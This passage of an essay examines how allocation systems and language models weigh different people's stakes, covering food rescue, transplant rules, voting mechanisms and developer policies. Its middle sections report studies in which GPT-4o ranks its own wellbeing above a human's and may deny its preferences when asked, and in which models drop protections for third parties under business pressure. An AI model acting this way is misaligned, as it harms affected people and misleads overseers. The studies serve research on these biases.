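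The results also don't show whether unequal votes helped, because Lee and colleagues report no simulation with equal votes. Since every group favoured needier organisations, equal votes might have worked just as well. They might even have sent more food to poor areas, because the staff emphasised travel time more than the other groups did.

A dispatcher makes the final decision after seeing the algorithm's top 12 recommendations and how each group ranked them on average. One volunteer worried that the staff gave too little weight to poverty and access to food. She trusted the charity less after seeing the staff's average model, but was pleased that dispatchers would see when other groups disagreed with them.

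### The people who eat the food

The recipient organisations' clients had no votes, so the organisations' staff represented them, as trustees would. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know where the food comes from, so they don't have the experience to judge how a match affects drivers or donors. 412 Food Rescue also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons, and some clients lack regular access to email or a phone. The researchers planned to include clients in the next version, with targeted recruitment and some teaching about how the service works.

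Clients were hard to contact, but the researchers had interviewed some for an earlier study, so they could evidently reach a few. Their other reason is weaker, because a client doesn't need to understand dispatching to know whether she can get to a pantry or cook what it gives her. Donors got 11 votes even though they also saw little of what happened to the food after it left them.

The study gives a reason to be careful about letting one group speak for another. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers would care most about short drives, but the volunteers' own models varied widely. One staff member concluded that she had mostly heard from people who complained. Nobody could check the recipient organisations' models against clients' views in the same way.

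Those organisations also represented the clients unevenly. A food pantry that served 500 people a month, an after-school programme that served 20, and an animal shelter each had 3 votes.

### A hypothetical reweighting

Suppose a smaller food-rescue service decided to weight all five groups by stake. The numbers of people and their stakes are invented.

| Group | People | Stake per person | Total stake | Weight by stake | Weight in the study |
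|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 60% | None |
| Recipient organisations' staff | 200 | 3 | 600 | 12% | 24% |
| Volunteers | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 20% | 19% |
| Food-rescue staff | 20 | 5 | 100 | 2% | 46% |
| Donors | 300 | 1 | 300 | 6% | 11% |

A donation can go to North, a nearby pantry in a well-off area; to South, a distant pantry in the poorest area; or to East, which is in between on both counts. Suppose the members of each group agree with one another:

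- Food-rescue staff and donors rank them North, East, South.
- Volunteers rank them East, North, South.
- Clients and recipient organisations' staff rank them South, East, North.

With three options, a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1. Multiplying by each group's percentage gives these Borda scores:

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the study | **133** | 119 | 48 |
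| Weights by stake, without clients | 90 | **150** | 60 |
| Weights by stake, with clients | 36 | 120 | **144** |

The food goes to North with the study's weights and to South with the new weights. Weighting the original four groups by stake moves it from North to East, and including the clients then moves it to South.

Farzulla recommends treating stakes as declared inputs, testing whether the result holds under other plausible scales, and listing the effects left out. In this example, South wins if each client has more than 3.6 points at stake, and East wins below that. North loses however small the clients' stake is, so the service could rule it out without knowing exactly how much the decision matters to clients.

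Clients would probably have an even larger share of the total in the real service. 412 Food Rescue had 380 eligible recipient organisations, each serving about 350 people a month on average, or roughly 133,000 people if nobody used more than one. Even if each client had only a small stake, their combined stakes could outweigh everyone else's. If so, and if recipient organisations' staff voted on clients' behalf, the staff would decide almost every match, and the results would depend heavily on whether they judged clients' interests correctly.

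The Borda count can also exaggerate small differences, because it treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Suppose clients prefer South to East by only 0.1 points each. They would then have a total of 50 points at stake between those two options, while recipient organisations' staff would have at most 600 and the volunteers, who rank East first and South last, would have 1,000. East would be better overall, but South would still win the vote. Separate weights for each pair of options would correct this.

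### Heart transplants: asking about results

In the heart transplant study described earlier, Zilberstein and colleagues gave every participant equal influence. They also asked about results for the whole system, whereas participants in Pittsburgh chose which organisation should get a donation.

This approach could help with the problem of the missing clients. A client who knows nothing about dispatching could still say whether she prefers a shorter trip to the pantry or a more reliable supply of food.

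Participants gave the most weight to life years gained and survival on the waiting list. They gave 0.12 to the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, 0.10 to transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match, 0.09 to transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities, and 0.04 to shorter travel distances. The table compares the policy optimised for these weights with the existing policy and with a simpler one that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

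| | Existing policy | Most life years | Policy based on participants' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average distance | 610 miles | 745 miles | 731 miles |

The new policy beat the existing one on every measure except distance, so it would look better under almost any weights that didn't put distance first. The participants' weights matter more in the choice between the second and third policies, because someone who cared only about life years would prefer the second.

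It therefore matters who the participants were. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, and 15 lived in the US Northeast. Another 22 people started the survey but didn't finish. The published demographics don't show whether anyone was waiting for a heart. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the policy as aligned with "human values", but the values are those of a small group from academic communities.

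### Heart transplants: asking patients and professionals

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US rules for allocating organs, ran a larger exercise in early 2024 that did include patients. It asked people to compare characteristics of heart transplant candidates, such as medical urgency and waiting time. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports 702 responses: 396 from transplant hospital professionals, 138 from patients or caregivers, 90 from staff of organ procurement organisations, 66 from the general public and 12 from laboratory professionals.

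Messick says the overall results are adjusted for the mix of respondents, and they match a simple average of the five groups' results. A laboratory professional's answers therefore counted 33 times as much as a hospital professional's and 11.5 times as much as a patient's or caregiver's. Giving groups equal votes can give individuals very unequal votes that are unrelated to their stakes.

The unequal votes made little difference in this case, because all five groups ranked the seven factors in the same order. Medical urgency got between 36.5% and 37.9% of the weight in every group. Priority for children got 23.7% overall and would have got 24.3% if every response had counted equally. In an earlier exercise on livers, patients and caregivers had different priorities from hospital professionals, so the number of votes each group gets could matter more there.

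Agreement between groups doesn't guarantee that a rule is fair to everyone. Respondents gave 14.1% of the weight to candidates who had previously donated an organ while alive. A network of children's heart specialists pointed out, in a comment on the OPTN's page for its *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update* (2024), that children can almost never be living donors, so they could not earn those points. The OPTN's heart committee can still correct this, because it sets the final weights and uses the exercise only as advice.

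### Unequal votes in systems built on language models

More recent proposals also give groups unequal votes. *Lark* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents that chooses between strategies by Borda count, multiplying each stakeholder's points by an "influence weight". It presents the Borda count as a way to avoid comparing effects on different people. Rankings alone avoid that comparison, but setting the influence weights requires it, because somebody has to decide whose ranking counts for more.

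*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a formula for governing language models that would weight seven groups, including regulators, industry and affected communities. Each group gets a score based partly on its expertise and how much it is affected, and its weight is proportional to e raised to the power of that score. Weight therefore rises much faster than impact. Suppose two groups score 3 and 1 for impact but are otherwise equal, and each point of impact adds one point to the overall score. The first group's weight is then about 7.4 times the second's, although its impact score is only three times as high. If the same impacts were scored as 6 and 2, the ratio would be about 55.

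Replacing the impact score with its logarithm would fix this, because the ratio would then be 3 on either scale. But the formula would still let expertise make up for a low impact score, so a group of experts whom a decision barely affects could outweigh the people it affects most.

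## How language models weigh people against each other

A language model without a voting formula has to weigh people by its own judgement. Developers' written rules cover people who aren't giving the model instructions, but they leave most of the weighing to the model.

### What developers tell their models about third parties

Anthropic calls those whose instructions Claude acts on *principals*. They are Anthropic itself, businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Claude should also care about the wellbeing of other people. If it negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows safety codes. This resembles the view that users direct the system within limits set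 by the claims of non-users.

Anthropic lists eight factors that affect how much weight Claude should give a possible harm:

| Factor | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Probability | The expected size of the loss |
| Severity, including whether the harm is reversible | The size of the loss |
| Counterfactual impact | What would happen without Claude's help |
| Breadth | How many people lose |
| Vulnerability | Who might be harmed |
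| Consent | Whether the person accepted the risk |
| Whether Claude is the direct cause | Claude's role |
| How responsible Claude is, for example if someone deceived it | Claude's role |

A developer needs the first three factors to estimate a person's stake. The last three aren't about stakes, so two people with the same loss can count differently. If Claude cancels one patient's appointment itself and only tells a user how to cancel another's, the first harm counts for more. People judge one another in much the same way, but this departs from weighting purely by stake. To illustrate vulnerability, Anthropic says Claude should be more careful in consumer products because vulnerable people may be using them. That protects users more than bystanders.

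Anthropic's list of harms also includes legal and reputational harm to the company itself. No other affected party has a separate entry in the list, although Anthropic doesn't want Claude to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help people.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the rules for its models, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

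That wording is broad enough to include non-users. But only OpenAI, developers and users can direct the model, just as only principals can direct Claude. Under both companies' rules, the welfare of people who can't direct the model still counts.

### Should the rules contain numbers?

Anthropic assigns no numerical weights to its eight factors, and OpenAI assigns none to its five values. Anthropic argues that judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations in ways that fixed rules can't.

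Another reason not to give each factor a number is that the factors can't simply be added together. Suppose a developer scored probability and severity from 0 to 10 and took the average. An impossible catastrophe would score 5, the same as a moderately bad harm that is moderately likely. Probability and severity have to be multiplied, and consent can sometimes cancel a harm, as when a user knowingly takes a risk that affects nobody else. This is a good argument against a crude scoring system, but it doesn't rule out better formulas.

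The main argument against leaving out numbers is that nobody can check the result. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes a model somewhat less predictable and transparent, and harder to evaluate. Without a rule for how many small harms equal one severe harm, a critic can't show that Claude struck the wrong balance. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* argues that much of the document is deliberately vague, which leaves a lot to the training process. It calls for more information about that process and data on how the new constitution changed Claude's behaviour.

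Developers could narrow the range of possible weights without publishing a formula, by publishing decisions about difficult cases. Suppose a system multiplies every non-user's gains and losses by a number k, and its developer says that it may gain its user 10 points if strangers lose 20, but not if they lose 40. Readers can then work out that k is between 0.25 and 0.5. If the developer says only that a loss of 10,000 is too high, readers learn only that k is above 0.001.

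In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many of the new examples in OpenAI's revision are too easy. Their answers are overdetermined, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. He otherwise finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

### Ranking five groups in business decisions

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. To find out how a model weighs people, someone has to test it.

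In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model trained to predict text, with the instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Each version ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as cutting costs or moving a facility. The cost-cutting prompt listed what each group wanted, including aggressive cuts for shareholders and no layoffs for employees. Park collected 400 rankings from each version, 50 per decision, and varied the order in which the groups appeared.

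| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

Park converted ranks into weights by giving 5 points for first place, 4 for second and so on, then dividing by the total of 15. Equal treatment would give each of the five groups a weight of 0.2. Customers' weight rose from about 0.21 to 0.27, while shareholders' fell from about 0.28 to 0.20, which put shareholders in the middle.

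The last row adds up the gaps between each group's weight and 0.2. With five ranked groups, this distance can't exceed 0.4, which it reaches when a model gives the same ranking every time. Both versions were therefore fairly consistent about which groups came first. But rankings don't show how much more one group counts than another. A model that always put customers slightly ahead of everyone else would look the same in the rankings as one that gave almost no weight to anyone else.

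Equal weights aren't necessarily the right target either. If a company cuts costs, its employees may lose their jobs while its customers get slightly slower service, and the proportionality principle would then give employees more weight. Park deliberately kept the scenarios generic and didn't specify how much each group stood to lose, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's priorities depend on the stakes. It is good evidence that training can change a model's default priorities, at least in one small model.

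### Trading lives in one group for lives in another

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how many members of one group a model would trade for one member of another. They repeatedly gave models two outcomes and asked which they preferred, with no option to call them equal. They asked each question in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first answer would count as indifference. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, then fitted a curve to each group:

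U(N) = a × ln N + b

N is a quantity, such as a number of lives, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number a measures how strongly the model's choices respond to quantity, and b measures how much they favour the group when N is 1.

The curves for GPT-4o implied that it would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Its choices placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people over another's when asked directly.

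### Weighting by stake and weighting by identity

A model weights people by stake when it gives more weight to those who would lose more, and by identity when nationality or religion leads it to give one person more weight than another who would lose just as much.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is weighting people by their identity or by how much a decision affects them, because the first is sometimes evidence of the second. For example, a model told only that one person is poor and another is rich can reasonably infer that losing $100 would hurt the poor person more.

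Differences in stakes don't explain GPT-4o's rates well. Life expectancy is lower in Pakistan than in the United States, so saving an American life would typically save more years. Priority for the worse off might explain why GPT-4o ranked Pakistani lives higher, but not why it valued one life in Japan, another rich country, as much as ten in the United States. Neither explanation obviously applies to Christians and atheists. Identity seems to have affected the choices, though the size of the effect is less certain.

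### How much to trust the exchange rates

The formula can turn a small preference into a large exchange rate. If two groups have the same a, the rate between them is

e^((difference in b) / a).

With a difference of 0.5, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 when a is 1, but about 12 to 1 when a is 0.2. A rate of 10 to 1 could therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that it slightly favours the group and hardly responds to the number of lives. Both are faults, but they need different remedies, so researchers should report a and b as well as the rate.

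The wording of the question may also affect the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues described each option as an observation and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model might therefore consider what else the observation suggests about the world, as well as the lives themselves. A direct question about whom to save would reduce this ambiguity.

The researchers tested whether the utilities were stable. They asked the questions in English and six other languages, added typos, changed the wording and labels, and placed questions inside long software-engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these changes, so the preferences are unlikely to be just noise. However, a high correlation across many different outcomes can hide changes in the gap between two similar ones, and exchange rates depend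 on those small gaps. Calculating the exchange rates separately in each language would test their stability more directly.

It is also unclear how much these utilities affect what models do. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but choosing a painting is very different from advising a hospital. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so its rates shouldn't be attributed to current models without new tests.

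Mazeika and colleagues suggest retraining models to match the choices of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated using profiles from US census data. They report that this reduced political bias. Nobody in the simulated assembly represents people in Japan or Pakistan, which limits its use as a remedy for unequal treatment of different countries. Each simulated citizen also gets one vote, regardless of how much the decision affects them.

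### Do answers change when the stakes do?

The curves also give some evidence of how models respond to stakes. Mazeika and colleagues varied how much wellbeing an individual would get and found that the logarithmic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely. They excluded individuals for whom it fitted poorly, so the published curves look somewhat tidier than the full data would.

On this curve, each tenfold increase in wellbeing adds the same amount of utility. Going from 1 unit to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100, although the second gain is ten times as large. A model that used the same curve for lives and maximised expected utility would rate saving 10 people for certain and a coin toss that saves either 1 or 100 equally, even though the coin toss saves 50.5 people on average. A hospital might have good reasons to avoid the gamble, but a model that follows this curve gives large losses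 too little weight compared with small ones.

Park's other experiment changed the pressure on the decision-maker. It included three scenarios in which a company could benefit at the expense of third parties. Under neutral wording, the base Llama model didn't favour the protective option in any of them, while the instruct version favoured it in all three. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it every time.

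Park then added one of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, a threat from competitors, or a crisis that would probably bankrupt the company without immediate savings. Three scenarios and three kinds of pressure make nine combinations. Park counted a reversal when a model chose the protective option less than half the time, but only in scenarios where the model had favoured that option under neutral wording. These were 19 of the 20 scenarios for the Llama instruct version and all 20 for the other two models.

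| Model | Reversals when third parties could be harmed | Reversals across all the scenarios counted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama instruct | 3 of 9 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 9 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 60 |

The default of protecting third parties was weaker than some others. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never reversed their choices about physical safety or honesty, but nearly half of GPT-5 mini's reversals, and Claude's only reversal, went against the interests of third parties.

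A system that weighs stakes might reasonably reverse its advice when a company is threatened with bankruptcy, because the threat raises the stakes for the company's owners and staff. A reminder about duties to shareholders doesn't raise anybody's stake, so it should have less effect. The published totals for third-party harm combine the three kinds of pressure, so they don't show which one changed the answers. The third parties' losses also stayed the same throughout, so it's unclear whether the systems would have protected them better if those losses had been larger.

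### A test that varies only the stake

Anyone with access to a model can test how it weighs people against each other by changing one person's loss and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to cancel a cleaner on the morning of a job. Cancelling would save the user $100, and the contract allows it, so the model can't settle the matter by pointing to a broken rule. The cleaner has turned down other work and would lose between $25 and $800, depending on the version of the question. Both people have the same income and savings, so it is reasonable to assume that a dollar matters about equally to each.

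For each amount, the tester asks the model 50 times to choose between cancelling and keeping the booking, and reverses the order of the options half the time. The table shows how often three imaginary models might recommend keeping the booking.

| Cleaner's loss | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| $50 | 10% | 2% | 62% |
| $100 | 50% | 4% | 58% |
| $200 | 90% | 14% | 64% |
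| $400 | 98% | 50% | 60% |
| $800 | 100% | 88% | 62% |

Model P changes its advice when the cleaner's loss equals the user's $100 gain, so it weighs the two equally. Model Q changes its advice when her loss reaches $400, so it gives a dollar lost by the cleaner a quarter of the weight of a dollar gained by the user (k = 100 / 400 = 0.25). Model R's advice protects the cleaner more often than not, regardless of the size of her loss. Someone who tested only the $100 case might conclude that R was the most considerate of the three.

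With 50 answers per amount, the margin of error near 50% is about 14 percentage points, so R's small ups and downs aren't evidence of a real difference. The tester should also repeat the test with different jobs and wordings, because 50 answers to one prompt can't show whether a pattern holds for other prompts. Describing some losses as "two days' pay" instead of a dollar amount would help show whether the model is responding to the loss or just to a larger number.

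The next step is to keep the loss fixed and change the cleaner's nationality or religion. If the model's advice switches at $100 for one cleaner and $200 for another with the same income and savings, it gives twice as much weight to the first cleaner's losses. This yields an exchange rate from practical advice, without asking the model to trade lives.

Testing how a model treats vulnerability requires two versions of the prompt. In the first, the cleaner has no savings and will miss her rent if she loses the money. The switching point should fall, because the same loss does her more harm. In the second, the prompt calls her "vulnerable" but makes clear that she can easily cover the loss. If the switching point falls just as far, the model is responding to the word rather than to what she stands to lose.

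Finally, the tester can give the model access to a simulated booking system and tell it to keep the user's costs down. The model may cancel a booking on its own, even if it advises against cancelling when asked.

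## Finding and preventing manipulation and error

A system can weigh people exactly as its developer intended and still decide badly, because the stakes it works from are wrong. People may overstate what they have to lose, or expect so little that they understate it. Some strong wishes shouldn't be given any weight, and a developer can create new stakes by making people dependent on its product.

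### Exaggerated stakes

If people who report larger stakes get more weight, everyone has a reason to report a larger stake. Suppose a clinic lets patients vote on whether to offer evening or morning appointments, and weights each vote by the stake the voter reports, from 0 to 10. Ten patients with jobs want evenings, and each has a true stake of 9. Twenty retired patients want mornings, and each has a true stake of 4.

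| | Evenings | Mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 90 | 80 |
| Two retired patients claim 10 | 90 | 92 |
| Everyone claims 10 | 100 | 200 |

Two exaggerated claims are enough to change the result. Once everyone exaggerates, the weights are equal and the clinic gets the same result as a simple head count. If the scale had no upper limit, the side that claimed the most would win.

When people exaggerate, their answers usually cluster at the top of the scale. The clinic could also tell only half the patients, chosen at random, that their answers will affect how much weight they get in the decision. If that half reports larger stakes than the other half, people are probably exaggerating. The clinic can check some claims against records, but not how much someone minds an early start.

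Raters in preference training can exaggerate too, even though nobody asks them how much they are affected. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences when they label answers. It proves that one such rater can make a method designed to maximise everyone's total welfare perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with all the others pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and gains a large influence over the result.

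A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the attainable welfare in the worst case, or 1% with 100 raters. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between two fixed options.

Their compromise is to estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer and take the median. Suppose five raters value a feature at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. If the last one pretends to value it at 30, the average rises from 2.2 to 7.6, but the median stays at 2. Under some further assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as raters label more comparisons. But the median also gives no extra weight to people whose stakes really are large, so in the housing vote, with 10 renters and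 90 owners, it would always reflect the owners' view.

### Giving everyone a limited budget of influence

A developer can discourage exaggeration by giving everyone the same total influence to divide among several decisions. A patient who exaggerates how much opening hours affect them then has less influence over the other decisions.

*Storable votes* are the simplest version. Each person gets one regular vote per decision, plus a few bonus votes to use on whichever decisions she likes. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2003) tested them on 182 students in groups of two, three or six. A computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and students earned money when a vote went their way.

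In theory, two people making two decisions would earn 93.7% of the highest possible total with storable votes and 90% with ordinary ones. The gain would be smaller for groups of six, and there would be none for groups of three. The students' earnings closely matched these predictions. Students earned more than they would have with ordinary votes in 10 of the 13 sessions, and the three exceptions all involved groups of three. Few students worked out the best strategy, but most cast more votes when they had more at stake, which was enough to bring their earnings close to the predicted levels.

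None of the students belonged to a permanent minority. *Minorities and Storable Votes* reports experiments with a permanent minority, which won occasionally, mostly when it cared a lot and the majority cared little. Total welfare rose or fell only slightly.

In a large electorate, the best strategy is to put every bonus vote on one's most important issue. Someone with stakes of 8 and 6 in two decisions then votes exactly like someone with stakes of 8 and 1. *Quadratic voting* avoids this by making each extra vote on the same issue more expensive. Casting x votes costs x² credits, so a person with a budget of B credits can choose any numbers of votes that satisfy

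x₁² + x₂² + … + x_K² ≤ B,

where K is the number of issues. The first vote on an issue costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more and the third 5 more. With 100 credits, the person with stakes of 8 and 6 does best by casting 8 votes and 6 votes, since 64 + 36 = 100. The person with stakes of 8 and 1 does best with about 9.9 and 1.2, if fractions are allowed.

Votes match stakes in this way only if people believe that every vote has the same chance of changing the result. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, study the original version, in which people buy votes on a single question with money. They show that although the belief about equal chances is, strictly speaking, false, the method still comes close to the highest possible total welfare when the electorate is large. But they measure welfare by willingness to pay, so poorer voters would appear to have less at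 stake than they do.

### The multi-issue mechanism

Flanigan and colleagues propose a related method for cases where a developer can't estimate stakes, or can't defend unequal weights in public. Each person votes on several questions and chooses a weight for each vote. The squares of her weights can't add up to more than 1. On each question, the option with the largest weighted vote wins.

They assume that people vote honestly, have no idea how others will vote, want the best result for themselves, and think their chance of deciding a question rises in proportion to the weight they put on it. A person's best weight for a question is then

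her stake in that question / √(the sum of the squares of all her stakes),

where a stake is the score of her favourite option minus the average score of the others. If each question has m options, the best option is worth at most δm² times as much as the winner. Here δ is the largest ratio between any two people's total stakes, with a total measured by the square root in the formula.

With three options and equal total stakes, the limit is 9. If some people have ten times as much at stake overall as others, it rises to 90. Like every method that gives people equal budgets, this one therefore depends on people having similar total stakes. Someone with stakes of 0.8 and 0.6 divides her budget the same way as someone with stakes of 8 and 6.

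The designer can make totals more equal through the choice of questions. Flanigan and colleagues suggest pairing a decision about public transport, which matters most to people without cars, with one about which potholes to fix. This becomes harder with more groups. Drivers who live beside a proposed bus stop have a lot at stake in both decisions, so the designer needs a third question, which may make the first two groups' totals unequal again.

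Whoever chooses the questions can also manipulate the results. Suppose a group cares about only one question and gives it a weight of 1. Adding a second question that matters just as much to the group lowers the group's weight on the first to about 0.71. Someone independent should choose the questions, and the developer should check whether dropping any one of them would change the results for the others.

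Fake accounts are another danger. Gitcoin's *Quadratic voting*, a guide for practitioners, recommends the method only when organisers can verify that participants are unique individuals. One person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on an issue. If she opens three more accounts and splits her credits equally among the four, she can cast 5 votes from each, or 20 in total. If every account comes with its own 100 credits, she can cast 40.

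### How budgets work with real political questions

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, asked 647 Californians about four propositions prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, including one on reporting undocumented immigrants. About half the participants got a bonus vote to use on one proposition. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each or one worth 2. Everyone also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was.

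Neither method changed any of the four results. To see what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group's answers. On average across several assumptions about how people vote, a minority won at least one proposition in 35% of the samples with storable votes and 30% with quadratic voting. When the simulated voters used their votes as the real participants had, storable votes recovered 29% of the welfare that majority voting missed and quadratic voting recovered 64%.

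These gains are uncertain, because the differences in average welfare between the methods were not statistically significant. Minority victories also sometimes lowered total welfare, in 28% of the samples where they occurred with storable votes and 36% with quadratic voting. One likely reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heaviest vote, but in theory only 24% should have.

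The study also measured welfare with the 100 points, which gave everyone the same total stake. It therefore can't show whether either method protects people who have more at stake overall.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, in *Who cares?* (2024), tested whether budgets produce more informative answers. They asked 3,551 US adults about ten policies. Some rated how strongly they supported or opposed each policy, some also rated how important it was to them personally, and the rest had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes. On the scale from oppose to support, answers on gun control bunched at strong support. Quadratic votes improved on that scale most consistently in predicting who would give money to a campaign or write to a senator. They also helped distinguish people a policy would directly benefit from those it wouldn't affect, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

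The quadratic method was harder to use. Cavaillé and colleagues lost 10% of the quadratic responses and 4% of the others, partly because more people dropped out. They also warn that two people who each cast three votes on an issue may not care about it equally.

### Voting to lose

Some rules give people a reason to hide a gain instead of exaggerating it. *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* (Biard, Diss and Larabi, 2026) studies a committee that votes on two unrelated projects. Members on the winning side of the first vote get less weight in the second, so that the same people are less likely to lose twice.

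In one example, members who vote for the winning side in the first round have their votes count for 0.6 in the second. Four of the five members would gain from the first project. If one of them votes against it, it still passes by 3 to 2, and she keeps a full vote for the second project. If two of them do this, the project fails even though four members wanted it. A smaller reduction in the winners' weight weakens the incentive to vote this way, but also gives the losers less protection. A developer could avoid the problem by basing any compensation on how decisions affected people instead of how they voted.

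### Large financial stakes

Weighting by stake need not let rich people dominate, even though they often have money in many things that public decisions affect. As Angell and Huseby's billionaire example showed, money at stake is not the same as interest at stake. If an investor stands to profit from a factory, other people's interests in clean air, places to walk or affordable housing also count, although they own nothing there, and those people may be more numerous. Angell and Huseby admit that some rich individuals will still have more influence than some poor ones because they have more interests.

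A developer can look for this problem by comparing people's total weights with their wealth. If the two rise together, the system may be treating pounds as welfare. Under the UK Treasury's income weights, described earlier, £1 million for someone with 100 times the median income counts about as much as £2,500 for a household with the median income.

### Interests that should not count

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its phone assistant should let people secretly track a partner's location. A controlling husband reports that he has 9 points at stake, and his wife would lose 7. If the developer counts both figures, it will allow secret tracking.

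Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle needs a moral filter to exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, but they don't say how to build one. The problem arises whenever a system measures stakes by how strongly people feel, and giving each person a fixed budget of credits doesn't solve it. One of the ten policies in the survey by Cavaillé and colleagues was the right of same-sex couples to adopt. An opponent could spend all 100 credits on it and cast 10 votes, even if the policy changed nothing in her own life.

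A useful check is to ask what would change for a person who never found out what the others were doing. If nothing would, the reported stake is probably a wish about how other people live. The check isn't enough on its own. The husband would lose information he uses, so the developer also has to decide that he has no claim to it.

The developer could easily use a filter like this to dismiss its critics, so it should write the filter down before seeing anyone's answers and use it to exclude interests rather than people. The husband's wish to track his wife gets no weight, but his interest in the phone's price or safety still counts.

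### Preferences lowered by deprivation

People who have adapted to hardship can underrate how much a decision affects them, and this can change the outcome. Suppose a home-care agency can pay for either a second weekly bath for 40 long-term clients or a better booking app. The clients have had one bath a week for years and rate a second at 2 points each, or 80 in total. The app is worth 150 points to everyone else, so the agency chooses the app. New clients with similar needs, who remember washing every day, rate the second bath at 6 points. If the 40 long-term clients rated it the same way, the bath would total 240 points and the agency would choose it instead.

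One sign of adaptation is a gap between the ratings of new and long-term clients. Another is a rise in ratings once people have tried the alternative. The agency could offer a second bath for a month and then ask again, or use ratings from people who have recently lived with both arrangements. Measuring capabilities, such as being able to see friends without embarrassment, would also help.

Correcting voting weights helps only if people vote for what would benefit them. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's example, women support their own domination, so giving them extra weight would strengthen the arrangement that lowered their expectations. Rights protect these women better because they keep certain options open whatever the vote. The women can still decline to use those rights, so nobody has to overrule their choices.

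### Stakes that the system creates

An AI service can raise people's stakes by changing how they live. Suppose a city gives 100 older residents an assistant that manages their medication. At first, losing it would harm each of them by 2 points. Two years later, they have dropped their old routines and the local pharmacy has closed its telephone service, so losing the assistant would harm each of them by 12 points. The city could now switch to another system that would benefit 300 other residents by 3 points each.

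| | Stakes in keeping the assistant | Stakes in switching |
|---|---|---|
| Using the residents' stakes at launch | 200 | 900 |
| Using their stakes two years later | 1,200 | 900 |
| With a year of help to change over | 100 | 900 |

The provider keeps its contract because people have become dependent on it, even if the assistant is no better than before. This gives providers a reason to make leaving difficult. To detect this, the city can check whether stakes grow with length of use while the quality of the service stays the same.

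Going back to the figures from launch would be wrong, because the residents really would suffer if the assistant disappeared overnight. Angell and Huseby hold that people's current interests determine their weight, however recent those interests are. A better remedy is to add the option of switching with a year of help for users. If that help would reduce each user's loss to 1 point, the city can switch without much harm to anyone. It could also require providers to let users take their records with them, which would keep leaving easy from the start.

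### Extreme stakes, caps and rights

If one person has 1,000 points at stake and 900 others have 1 each, she outweighs the rest combined and decides the question alone. Proportionality requires this if the figures are right, but it also means one false or mistaken figure can decide the result.

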